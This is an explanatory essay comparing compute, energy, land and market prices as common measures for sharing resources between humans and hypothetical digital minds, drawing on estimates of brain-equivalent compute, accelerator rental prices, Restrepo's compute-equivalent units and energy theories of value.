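# Compute, energy, matter and time as a common measure of resources for humans and digital minds

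## Why a common unit is needed and what each kind of mind consumes

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. People who write about digital minds usually assume, for the sake of argument, that such minds would have interests that count morally, and then ask how humans ought to share the world with them. Sharing requires a common unit because the two kinds of mind need mostly different things. Humans live on food, land, housing and fuel, while a digital mind would need chips, memory and electricity. A rule like "equal shares" or "one percent for humans" therefore means nothing until someone specifies what is being shared. If humans kept only one percent of the world's farmland, nearly everyone would starve, whereas nearly everyone could still eat if humans kept only one percent of the world's AI chips.

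*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) coined the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea comes from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets so much more out of every good than anyone else that maximising total happiness means giving it everything. A digital mind might come close to this if it needed few resources to run, or if it thought thousands of times faster than a human and so lived through far more in a calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom also list fast copying as a route, but a forum post from the consultancy Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, reasonably objects that although a huge population of digital minds would enjoy a lot of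 well-being in total, its size is not evidence that its members turn resources into well-being efficiently.

A claim that one mind uses resources more efficiently than another is incomplete unless it names the resource. Shulman and Bostrom move between energy, dollars and plain "resources", and they never name the unit when they suggest a future in which humans keep 0.01 percent. Their discussion of a basic income shows why the unit matters. If every mind gets the same number of dollars and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment falls towards what keeps a digital mind running, which may be far below what keeps a human alive. If the state aims for equal benefits instead, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Both policies are equal in some unit, and humans do badly under both. The Arb Research post answers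 that states already pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people call this unfair. That seems right, but saying that someone needs more assumes a way to compare needs.

### Joules, watts, operations and bits

Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is one joule per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and *compute* is the usual word for this kind of capacity. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and eight bits make a byte.

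Some of these are stocks and some are flows. A stock is an amount at a moment: joules in a battery, hectares of land, bytes of memory. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like watts, FLOP/s or a yearly harvest. Confusing the two leads to wrong calculations. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3×10²² operations. At that rate, a promise of 3×10²² operations is used up after a year, while a promise of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s continues.

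### What a human consumes

An adult eats roughly 2,500 kilocalories a day, which is about 120 watts, of which the brain uses around 20. Growing food takes land, and humanity farms a bit under 5 billion hectares of cropland and pasture. That is a little over half a hectare per person, though people who ate less meat could manage on much less. People also need housing, but no physical constant determines how much, since floor space depends far more on wealth and custom than on biology.

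Food is a small part of the energy people use. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 72.93 gigajoules per person, an average of 2.3 kilowatts, which is about nineteen times the energy in food. Supply per person is 8.6 kilowatts in the United States, 0.85 kilowatts in India, and about 140 watts in Eastern Africa, which is little more than the energy in food. These figures cover commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so they exclude firewood and food. It is hard to derive a human need from them, because need gives way to preference somewhere between 140 watts and 8.6 kilowatts, and nobody has a formula for finding that point.

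The supply also can't stop. A person dies within minutes without air, days without water, and weeks or months without food, so nobody can trade all of this year's food for twice as much next year.

### What a digital mind would consume

Everything on the digital side of this comparison rests on an assumption, because nobody knows what a computer would need to host a mind with interests that matter, or whether a computer can host one at all. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question by counting systems with observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. But a comparison of resources needs an example, and the natural choice is a mind that takes about as much computation as a human brain.

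Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He relied most on estimating the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Another method scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, and a third uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates are for matching the brain's performance at tasks, given the right software. Having experiences could require more or less computation.

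Newer work has not narrowed the range. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with a middle value of 10¹⁶, and attributes the spread to what is counted. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives the low end. Adding the processing in the neurons' branches and then the slower chemical signalling raises the figure. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6×10¹⁶ to 1.72×10¹⁸, but assumes neurons fire at their maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Neurons mostly fire far more slowly, so this looks more like an upper limit than an estimate.

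Copying a brain in detail could take far more computation than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation of their electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter.

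A digital mind might look nothing like a brain, so Shiller also considers language models as a yardstick. Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, needs about 1.4×10¹² FLOP/s to process 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, roughly 700 times less than 10¹⁵. For the much larger Llama-3 405B he gives 8×10¹⁴, which appears to be a mistake, because his own rule of two operations per parameter per token gives 8×10¹³.

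This report uses a digital mind running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as its example, though the real requirement could be far higher or lower. Sharma treats 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic sustained rate for 2026 hardware, well below advertised peaks. At that rate, the example mind draws one kilowatt. Carlsmith's range of compute estimates corresponds to 10 watts to 100 kilowatts, and a simulation that included metabolism would take 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's total energy use. Cooling, power conversion and networking typically add 20 to 50 percent, although Sharma's rate already allows for some of that.

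NVIDIA's Rubin is a current accelerator, a chip for AI work. NVIDIA lists its rack of 72 Rubins as in full production. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, from Tom's Hardware, gives each chip a power rating of 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8. At Sharma's rate, one Rubin could run a little over two specimens. Shiller gives top chips a life of five to eight years, so the mind would have to replace its hardware several times in a human lifetime.

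The count is much lower when measured by memory instead of speed. Sharma puts the brain's storage at about 10¹⁵ bytes (one petabyte). Zanichelli and colleagues list El Capitan, an American supercomputer, at 1.74×10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could perform enough operations for about 1,700 specimens, but could hold only five in memory if the whole petabyte has to sit where the processors can reach it quickly. The mismatch is also growing. Peak FLOP/s have tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the whole anatomy at every time step. An allowance that specifies only FLOP/s might therefore be almost useless to its holder.

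The specimen's operators can save its state, switch it off and resume it later, and by assumption it loses nothing except calendar time. While paused, it still takes up storage but needs almost no power. Operators can also speed it up by adding hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be close to linear at first, so that twice the speed takes about twice the hardware. If so, a subjective year takes about 3×10²² operations and 32 gigajoules, whether it lasts a calendar year on half a Rubin or nine hours on a thousand times as much hardware. "One digital mind" is therefore an imprecise quantity. Shiller assumes two hours of activity a day for a robot assistant and ten subjective years per calendar year for a virtual researcher, a 120-fold difference in subjective time.

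| Need | One human | One digital mind (assumed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to keep going | 120 W of food | 1 kW of electricity |
| Energy with overheads | 2.3 kW, world average | 1.2 to 1.5 kW |
| Land | a little over half a hectare of farmland, plus housing | part of a rack, plus land for the power supply |
| Storage | none outside the body | about 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Chips | none | half an accelerator by speed, far more by memory |
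| Interruption | fatal within minutes to months | harmless |

On these numbers, a digital mind is not obviously cheap to run. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that digital minds will cost much less to sustain than humans, and give the example of the energy that keeps one human alive for a month running ten digital minds for a year. The Arb Research post objects that they offer little evidence for the general claim, and the objection holds for a brain-sized mind on today's hardware. Their example implies a ratio of 120 to one, and 2.3 kilowatts divided by 120 is 19 watts, about what a human brain uses. To run the specimen on 19 watts, chips would have to be some fifty times more efficient than Sharma's figure. That isn't far-fetched, since Shiller puts the current improvement at around 40 percent a year, which would take about twelve years to reach fiftyfold. If a mind fits into something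 the size of Llama-2 7B, it draws only 1.4 watts today, and the example understates the savings. Electricity and primary energy are not quite the same thing, which shifts these figures somewhat. The comparison depends mainly on how big a digital mind is, which is uncertain, and very little on the price of electricity.

### Ranking bundles and measuring them

Economists call a list of amounts, like either column of the table, a *bundle*. An *index* is a rule that turns a bundle into a single number or rank. The simplest kind multiplies each amount x by a weight w and adds up the results:

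I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The difficulty with a common unit is choosing how much weight to give each resource. If only energy counts, the average human consumes more than a digital mind, at 2.3 kilowatts to about 1.3. If only land counts, the human's lead is far larger. If only computer operations count, the human, strictly speaking, needs nothing.

An index would be easier to build if it only had to rank. If a mind prefers bundle A to bundle B, and B to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this as well as 1,000, 2 and 1 do, because a ranking doesn't show how *much* better A is. "One percent" is a claim about how much, so it requires numbers that one can add and divide.

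If we know how an agent chooses between gambles, we can compare the sizes of two improvements for that agent. In the standard construction, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, these choices determine a utility function u, except that any function au + b, with a greater than zero, describes the same choices equally well. Because a and b are arbitrary, we cannot tell from the choices of a human and a digital mind whether one unit of the human's utility matches one unit of the digital mind's. Shulman and Bostrom discuss proposals to rescale everyone's preferences so that each agent gets equal say, but a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person.

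Joules and hectares avoid this problem because anyone can add and divide them. But they measure the amount of a resource, not how much it benefits whoever holds it.

### Four tests for a unit

Joules and hectares are easy to measure. FLOP/s are harder to measure than one might expect, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Shiller lists NVIDIA's B200 at 1.8×10¹⁶ operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4×10¹³ with 64-bit numbers, a 450-fold difference.

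A common unit should respect what each party wants. If it counts two bundles of resources as equal, a holder who swaps one for the other shouldn't consider themselves worse off. A petabyte of memory does not compensate a person for losing a field they need for food, whatever value the index assigns to the petabyte.

If computing efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, a watt will support about 29 times as much computation in ten years, while a watt of food will still feed less than a hundredth of a person. A share set in watts would therefore still indicate how well a human can be fed, but not how much computation a digital mind can run.

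A common unit should not favour one kind of mind by construction. Humans seem to use a lot of resources when measured in hectares and very little when measured in FLOP/s, before anyone has examined what they need. This test is the hardest to apply because humans and digital minds do have different needs. A unit isn't biased just because humans need more of it, but it is suspect if only one kind of mind uses it.

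## Market prices as the exchange rate between food, land and compute

The simplest way to compare a field with a rack of chips is by price. Adding up the prices of everything in a bundle gives a total in dollars, so the shares held by a human with a farm and a digital mind with a data centre are measured in the same unit. In the index above, the weights are the prices.

If a digital mind rents an accelerator for an hour, someone else goes without it. In a competitive market, the rent is about what that hour was worth to the next bidder, and the same is true of the price of a tonne of wheat. The price of a bundle of resources therefore approximates the value others give up when someone holds it, which makes price a natural basis for fair shares.

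Prices also don't require anyone to decide what is good for a mind, which is a big advantage given how little anyone knows about what digital minds would want. Suppose an accelerator-hour costs as much as 14 kilograms of wheat. Someone who would give up 20 kilograms for another hour will keep buying hours until one more is worth only 14 to them, and someone who would give up only 5 will sell hours. When trading stops, everyone who holds both goods values one more hour at 14 kilograms, however much they differ in other ways. A digital mind would probably keep no wheat, but it could sell any it got.

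Wheat, farmland, electricity and accelerator-hours already have market prices, whereas someone would have to invent any other common unit and persuade governments to use it.

### What an accelerator-hour buys

NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is still a standard reference for rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53.

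Wheat and electricity prices vary by place and grade, so the conversions below assume 20 cents for a kilogram of wheat and 9 cents for a kilowatt-hour at an industrial site, which are round numbers close to recent American prices. The two earlier rental prices are also rough. Only the accelerator price changes in the table.

| Date | One H100-hour | In wheat | In electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, common listings | $4 to $8 | 20 to 40 kg | 44 to 89 kWh |
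| Late 2025, cheaper listings | about $2 | 10 kg | 22 kWh |
| October 2026, completed rentals | $2.74 | 14 kg | 30 kWh |
| October 2026, advertised | $3.53 | 18 kg | 39 kWh |

The exchange rate fell by half or more in two years and then rose by about a third. A rule that treated 20 kilograms of wheat and one H100-hour as equal shares in late 2023 would have been off by a factor of two by late 2025, although the wheat fed people just as well and the chip was just as fast. A defender of prices can reply that a measure of the burden on others should change in this way, because accelerators became more plentiful and using one deprived other people of less. I think this reply works if we want to measure the burden a share places on others, but not if we want to measure what it does for its holder.

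An H100 and its cooling use about one kilowatt-hour of electricity in an hour, but renting the H100 for that hour costs as much as thirty kilowatt-hours. Most of the rent pays for the chip, the building and the network. Measuring a digital mind's consumption by market price therefore gives a very different result from measuring it by energy.

At its advertised peak, an H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it could at best run one digital mind of the size assumed earlier, at a cost of about $24,000 a year. An adult who lived on nothing but wheat would need around 270 kilograms a year, which costs $54. American cropland rents for roughly $400 a hectare a year, so the half hectare or so that feeds an average person would cost about $200, the price of three days of H100 time. People need much more than calories, but at today's market prices the digital mind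 costs more, even though it uses slightly less energy than the average human.

The answer also depends on which part of the hardware is scarce. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists October prices from the cloud company Massed Compute of $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, the previous generation. The A100 costs over 50 percent more per operation but half as much per gigabyte of memory, because both chips have 80 gigabytes. If the example mind had to keep its whole petabyte in fast memory, it would need 12,500 A100s, at about $17,000 an hour. The price of compute for the same mind can thus differ by a factor of several thousand.

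Prices have a deeper problem when they are used to set shares of the whole. The world grows about 800 million tonnes of wheat a year, worth $160 billion at 20 cents a kilogram. According to an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi, which appears in the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The wheat harvest's market value is therefore between an eighth and a little over a third of that. Losing the wheat could still be the greater disaster, because a price reflects the value of having a little more or less of something. People would pay far more for a tenth of the harvest if it were all that remained than if they already had the other nine tenths. Prices work well for comparing small exchanges between a human and a digital mind, but much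 less well for a rule like "humans keep one percent of everything", because carrying out the rule would change the prices it was based on.

### Indices and futures for compute

Wheat has standard grades, so a buyer knows the quality of a bushel without seeing it. Compute is only starting to get something similar. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, announced futures on the rental price of two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. These contracts would use daily indices from the data company Silicon Data. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies buying identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing it.

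CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes a cash-settled contract for 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. At $2.74 an hour, a contract would be worth about $2,000. Traders could buy contracts for each of the next 36 months, and the prices would provide a public forecast of the exchange rate between compute and everything else with a price.

CME planned to launch compute futures on 5 October, but first needed the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to finish its review. On 23 October its chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). He had already complained about the long review, since the prediction market Kalshi offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In mid-November the exchanges Nodal and Architect were also seeking approval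 for compute futures (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

The CFTC's reasons for caution matter for using these prices to divide the world's resources. Its preliminary view is that companies mostly agree prices in private deals, that prices vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract, and that large firms may have enough power to manipulate them. It also thinks compute may not yet be fungible, meaning that one unit can't replace another. The industry hasn't settled on an index either. Chmiel (2026) reported in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect were each building contracts on a different benchmark.

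These problems arise mostly because the market is young, and compute may well become as standardized as wheat. Even then, the index would give the price of an hour on a particular chip. A separate rule would have to convert that hour into the amount of thinking a digital mind does in that time.

### Pricing human work in compute

A market can also price people's work in compute. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models how this would work in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. His model isn't about digital minds with interests of their own, but it contains the most developed proposal for putting humans and computers on one scale.

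Each kind of work can come from people, from computers, or from both:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, and Q is the compute used for the work. The number α is the compute it takes to do what one person does. If α is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for some job, then 10¹⁷ FLOP/s does the work of ten people. For physical jobs, Restrepo lets Q stand for a mix of energy and compute. He expects enough compute could make up even for a missing "human touch", so a therapist's α would be high but finite.

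He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work and that total compute grows without limit. He also distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food or energy, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or literature. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. The first result is that computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work. If some of it were left to humans alone, it would stay the same size while everything else expanded, and moving some compute there would raise output. People may still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and some supplementary work may be done only by people.

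Restrepo defines the *compute-equivalent units* (CEU) of a skill as the largest α among the jobs that people with that skill can do. For example, if a nurse's α is 10¹⁴ for keeping records and 10¹⁶ for caring for patients, an hour with patients saves a hundred times as much compute as an hour on records. It is therefore efficient for her to spend all her time with patients, and the CEU of her skill is 10¹⁶.

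In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, a person doing a job is interchangeable with α units of compute doing it. The economy therefore behaves as if it had one big pool of compute, made up of the real computers plus the compute that people save. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Output Y is then proportional to the pool:

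Y = A × (Q + sum of everyone's CEU)

A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other, so better computers make workers more productive. After AGI they only add up. In a competitive market, people earn what their work adds to output, so the wage is

W = A × CEU

People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this, because if they cost more, employers would use computers.

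Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each have a CEU of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the economy's computers supply 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The people contribute 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 9 percent of the combined pool. If computer capacity grows a hundredfold, output grows about 91-fold. Each worker earns the same wage as before, but the workers' share of the pool falls to 0.1 percent. As computer capacity keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero, even though wages never fall.

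Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ FLOP/s, its long-run limit at perhaps 10⁵⁴, and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have a combined capacity of 8×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁷ FLOP/s.

| World compute | Human share at 10¹⁶ per brain | Human share at 10¹⁸ per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 99.999 percent | 99.99999 percent |
| 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s | 8×10⁻²⁷ percent | 8×10⁻²⁵ percent |

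Elsewhere Restrepo uses 10¹⁵ per brain as the low end, which makes the human share of compute about 99.99 percent today and the final share ten times smaller. His figure for current compute is from 2023 and roughly equals the peak output of a million H100s. Bandi's estimate of $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year would buy 18 to 54 million H100s at $24,000 each. With that many, the human share is still above 99.9 percent at 10¹⁶ per brain.

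These percentages are upper limits on labour's share of income in the AGI economy. They aren't predictions for today's economy, because AGI in Restrepo's sense hasn't arrived. The limit reaches 50% when computers match the total computing capacity of all human brains. Starting from 10²¹, that takes 16 to 23 doublings.

Estimating the CEU from the brain's computation is also a shortcut. In the model, the wage depends on how much compute a *job* takes, and a program may do someone's job with far less computation than the person's brain performs, or far more. At $2.74 for an hour of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Restrepo's range for the brain gives hourly wages from $27 to $2,740. If a job takes only 10¹² FLOP/s, the wage is about a quarter of a cent an hour.

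### What the discussants dispute

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise the model but question several of its assumptions. They doubt that α is finite for all work, since people watch sport to see humans struggle and win. They add that this may matter little, because the economy could grow without limit even if computers did only part of the work. I agree, and such work does little for human wages overall unless people spend a large part of their income on it.

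Their objection to constant returns is more serious. If output depends only on labour and compute, doubling both doubles output, but the supply of rare earths and other materials may not double. They point out that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. This matters a lot here because humans need land for food. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than before AGI, since some of them could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other finite resources, and farmland is one of these.

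Thompson and colleagues also note that Restrepo's output function covers both production and how much people value the products. As people get richer, they want different things, and they can have enough of some of them. This is a problem for a common unit, because a being that already has plenty of everything might value another unit of output very little, and the price A would not reflect that.

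Finally, they object that compute grows in the model without anyone paying for it. They show that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Those figures are for general-purpose processors, and AI chips have improved faster since. They also cite work suggesting that human labour will stay cheaper than computer vision in some tasks for decades. If they are right, the human share will fall more slowly, but the formula for measuring it stays the same.

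### What a person's work saves and what a person needs

Compute-equivalent units (CEUs) pass some of the tests for a common unit fairly well, since they don't require any view about welfare and they cover humans and computers with one number. But they measure how much compute society saves because a person works. A baby and someone too ill to work both have a CEU of zero, and two people who eat the same amount and pay the same rent can have CEUs that differ by a factor of a thousand.

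Nothing in the wage formula refers to food. Suppose that, thanks to better software, the most demanding job someone can do now takes 10¹² FLOP/s, while the price of compute is still $2.74 for an hour of 10¹⁵. Eight hours of work earn two cents, which buys about 370 kilocalories of wheat. The market has priced the work correctly and the worker starves. (If software improved equally for *all* jobs, A would rise in proportion, because each unit of compute would produce more, and wages would stay put. The danger is in falling behind other kinds of work, or in food prices rising.)

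In Restrepo's model, most income goes to whoever owns the compute. He doesn't claim that people should live on their wages, and he suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, an idea close to proposals for universal basic compute. Either way, a person's share would no longer depend on their CEU.

### Starting from equal budgets

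Market prices depend on who has money. If digital minds own most of the wealth, the price of land will depend mainly on what they want land for. A critic might conclude that this makes prices useless for judging fairness. Economists have a good reply, which is to give everyone the same purchasing power before they trade.

Duncan Foley proposed in *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967) that a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Economists call such a division envy-free. Hal Varian showed in *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974) that a competitive market with equal budgets produces one. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so I could have bought your bundle. I chose mine instead, so I don't prefer yours. The division is also efficient, in the sense that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

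Suppose a human and a digital mind share 100 units of land and 100 units of compute, and each starts with 50 of both. The human wants to spend 90 percent of any budget on land and the rest on compute. The digital mind wants to spend 90 percent on compute and the rest on land for its power supply. At equal prices, they trade until the human has 90 units of land and 10 of compute, and the digital mind has 10 of land and 90 of compute. The two shares cost the same, and each party prefers its own share to the other's. Reaching this arrangement doesn't require comparing one mind's utility with another's, such as by working out whether land matters more to a human than compute does to a digital mind.

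This seems to me the best version of the case for prices, but it assumes a lot. Someone has to decide who gets a budget, which is hard if a mind can copy itself. Someone also needs the authority to pool the resources and hand them out equally, although most resources already have owners. Each trader must be too small to move prices, and the CFTC's worry about dominant firms suggests that the compute market doesn't meet this condition yet.

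Labour is another difficulty. If budgets cover only land and chips, people and digital minds still earn A × CEU, so their purchasing power becomes unequal again once they are paid. If everyone's earning power were pooled as well, a very skilled worker would have to buy back their own free time at a high price. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in productivity, a division that is both efficient and envy-free may not exist.

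Dividing resources by equal budgets also ignores the difference between needs and tastes. With $1,000 a year each, at the prices above, a human could buy enough wheat to live on and have most of the money left, while the example mind could run for about 15 days and stay harmlessly paused for the rest of the year. With $40 each, the mind could run for about 15 hours and then pause until next year's payment, but the human could not afford the $54 of wheat needed to survive the year. The division would still be envy-free, because the human could not have survived on 15 hours of compute either.

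## Energy and free energy as the measure of a share

Everything a human or a digital mind does takes energy. People get it from food and fuel, and computers get it from electricity, but both can be measured in joules. Unlike a price, a quantity of energy doesn't depend on who has money, since a kilogram of wheat holds about four kilowatt-hours of food energy whatever it costs. A rule like "five kilowatts each" needs little more than the meters power companies already have.

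The ecological economist Robert Costanza argues in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future* that machines can often replace workers, and one metal can often replace another, but nothing can replace the ability to do work. Energy is also the only input that reaches the planet from outside in significant quantities.

Measuring resources by energy instead of price would greatly change the exchange rates between them. An hour on an H100 uses as much electrical energy as there is food energy in a quarter of a kilogram of wheat, but at market prices that hour is worth 14 kilograms. A person's yearly wheat is therefore worth about twenty hours on the chip at market prices, and more than a thousand hours by energy.

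### Energy certificates

The Technocracy movement, which the engineer Howard Scott led in the United States in the 1930s, wanted to replace money with equal shares of energy. The *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), an online edition of the movement's textbook, describes the plan. A central authority would meter all the energy that North America used. It would set aside enough for new roads, factories, hospitals, schools and the care of children, and divide the rest equally among adults as certificates. Every article would cost the energy used to make it. Nobody could save certificates, sell them or give them away, and they would expire after two years.

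The textbook's example is an income of 100,000 kilocalories a day. That is 4.8 kilowatts, about forty times the energy in a person's food and twice today's average energy supply per person. It would run three or four of the example digital minds, or one of them at three or four times its normal speed.

The Technocrats wanted equal incomes because they expected the income to be more than anyone could consume. A person has only 24 hours a day and sleeps for a third of them, so paying some people more would have been pointless. Fezer (1938) accordingly warns in the movement's pamphlet, *The Energy Certificate*, that the certificates wouldn't work under scarcity. A digital mind has no such limit, because it can use almost any amount of energy by running faster. With enough digital minds, energy would be scarce however much there was.

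The certificates also can't ration things whose scarcity has little to do with energy. An hour on an H100 would cost one kilowatt-hour plus a little for making the chip, but its market price is the same as that of thirty kilowatt-hours. At the lower price, there would be far more buyers than chips. Bare land would cost nothing because nobody spent energy to make it, so the authority would need another rule for deciding who gets it.

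Fezer leaves human energy out of the calculation because it came to less than 2 percent of the total. The proportion is similar in the United States today, where food is about 1.4 percent of a person's energy supply. Leaving it out was sensible for an engineer planning factories. But a unit for dividing resources between humans and digital minds has to show whether people can eat, and a shortfall of 1.4 percent in the total could be the whole food supply.

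### Energy theories of value and their critics

The Technocrats refused to talk about value, but others argued that energy explains what things are worth. Berndt (1982), in *From technocracy to net energy analysis*, groups both under "recurring energy theories of value". Martinez-Alier's *Energy-Related Issues in Early Economic Literature* begins with Sergei Podolinsky, who studied the flow of energy through farming in the nineteenth century.

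The best-known modern version comes from the ecologist Howard T. Odum. In an essay that Mother Earth News republished, Odum argued that the true value of energy to society is *net* energy, which is what remains after subtracting the energy used to obtain and concentrate it. An oil well that burns half a barrel for every barrel it produces yields only half a barrel of net energy. He later developed *emergy*, which adds up all the energy that went into making something, usually expressed as an equivalent amount of sunlight. This total includes human labour and the work of nature, according to Resilience's *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited*.

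Costanza, Odum's student, looked for the connection in data. His measure was *embodied energy*, the energy someone uses directly to make a product plus the energy embodied in everything they buy to make it. Suppose a bakery burns 2 megajoules per loaf and uses flour that took 3 megajoules to produce. Without counting the baker, the loaf embodies 5 megajoules. If the baker uses 2.3 kilowatts around the clock and works 40 hours a week, each working hour accounts for about 35 megajoules. At seven loaves an hour, that adds about 5 megajoules to each loaf, doubling the total.

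Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, calculated the energy embodied in the output of 87 sectors of the American economy and checked how closely it followed the output's dollar value. They treated households as a sector that consumes goods and produces labour. In the 1967 data, the fit without labour was poor, with an R² of 0.39 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none). Including labour raised it to 0.87.

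Critics suspected that the fit was an artefact, because every sector pays wages and adding a large input they all share should make them look more alike. Costanza and Herendeen tested this by inventing other patterns of labour use. When they assigned little labour to the sectors that really use a lot, and vice versa, R² fell to 0.01, so the fit depends on how labour is distributed across sectors.

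This is a good answer to the simple form of the objection, but it doesn't make energy a substitute for price. Even with labour included, energy per dollar varied widely between sectors, with a standard deviation of 64 percent of the mean. The authors say that their result holds for large aggregates and needn't hold for individual transactions. They also measured labour by what employers paid for it, so a surgeon who earns five times as much as a cleaner counts for five times as much energy, although the two need about the same amount of food. This brings back some of the income inequality that an energy unit was supposed to avoid.

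Few people liked Costanza's result. Odum thought money left out too much for the correlation to exist, and economists thought one input among many couldn't explain prices. Costanza now prefers the term "energy cost". Costs and prices tend to converge in a well-functioning market, which would explain the correlation, but he no longer thinks embodied energy measures everything that contributes to human well-being.

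According to *The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels*, critics mocked the approach as the "Btu theory of value", after the British thermal unit (about 1,055 joules). The economist David Huettner concluded in *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations* (1976) that the approach's weights "contain little information of use to decision makers". He wanted ordinary economics to absorb the insights of ecologists and energy analysts instead.

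Georgescu-Roegen (1979), an economist who took thermodynamics seriously, attacked what he called the "energetic" dogma in *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, arguing that "matter matters, too". Wear and rust scatter materials, and he doubted that any amount of energy could recover all of them. Critics replied that enough free energy could do so in principle, and they are probably right about the physics. But the joule still fails as a common unit, because the energy needed to recover a gram of copper depends on how thinly it is spread.

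Labour and time are also hard to measure in terms of energy. A field of wheat takes months to ripen however much diesel the farmer has. A digital mind with plenty of electricity but no chips can't run, and it may have to wait years for someone to build a chip factory.

### Free energy and the cost of erasing a bit

A computer that draws a kilowatt-hour of electricity gives off a kilowatt-hour of heat. The energy still exists, as the first law of thermodynamics requires, but it can no longer run the computer. The computer has used up *free energy*, the part of a store of energy that can do work in given surroundings.

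How much of an amount of heat Q is free energy depends on its temperature T and the temperature of the surroundings T₀, both in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero:

free energy = Q × (1 − T₀/T)

If the surroundings are at 300 K (27 °C), a joule of heat from a furnace at 1,500 K can do 0.8 joules of work. A joule of heat in a chip's cooling water at 330 K can do only 0.09 joules. A joule of electricity can do almost a full joule of work.

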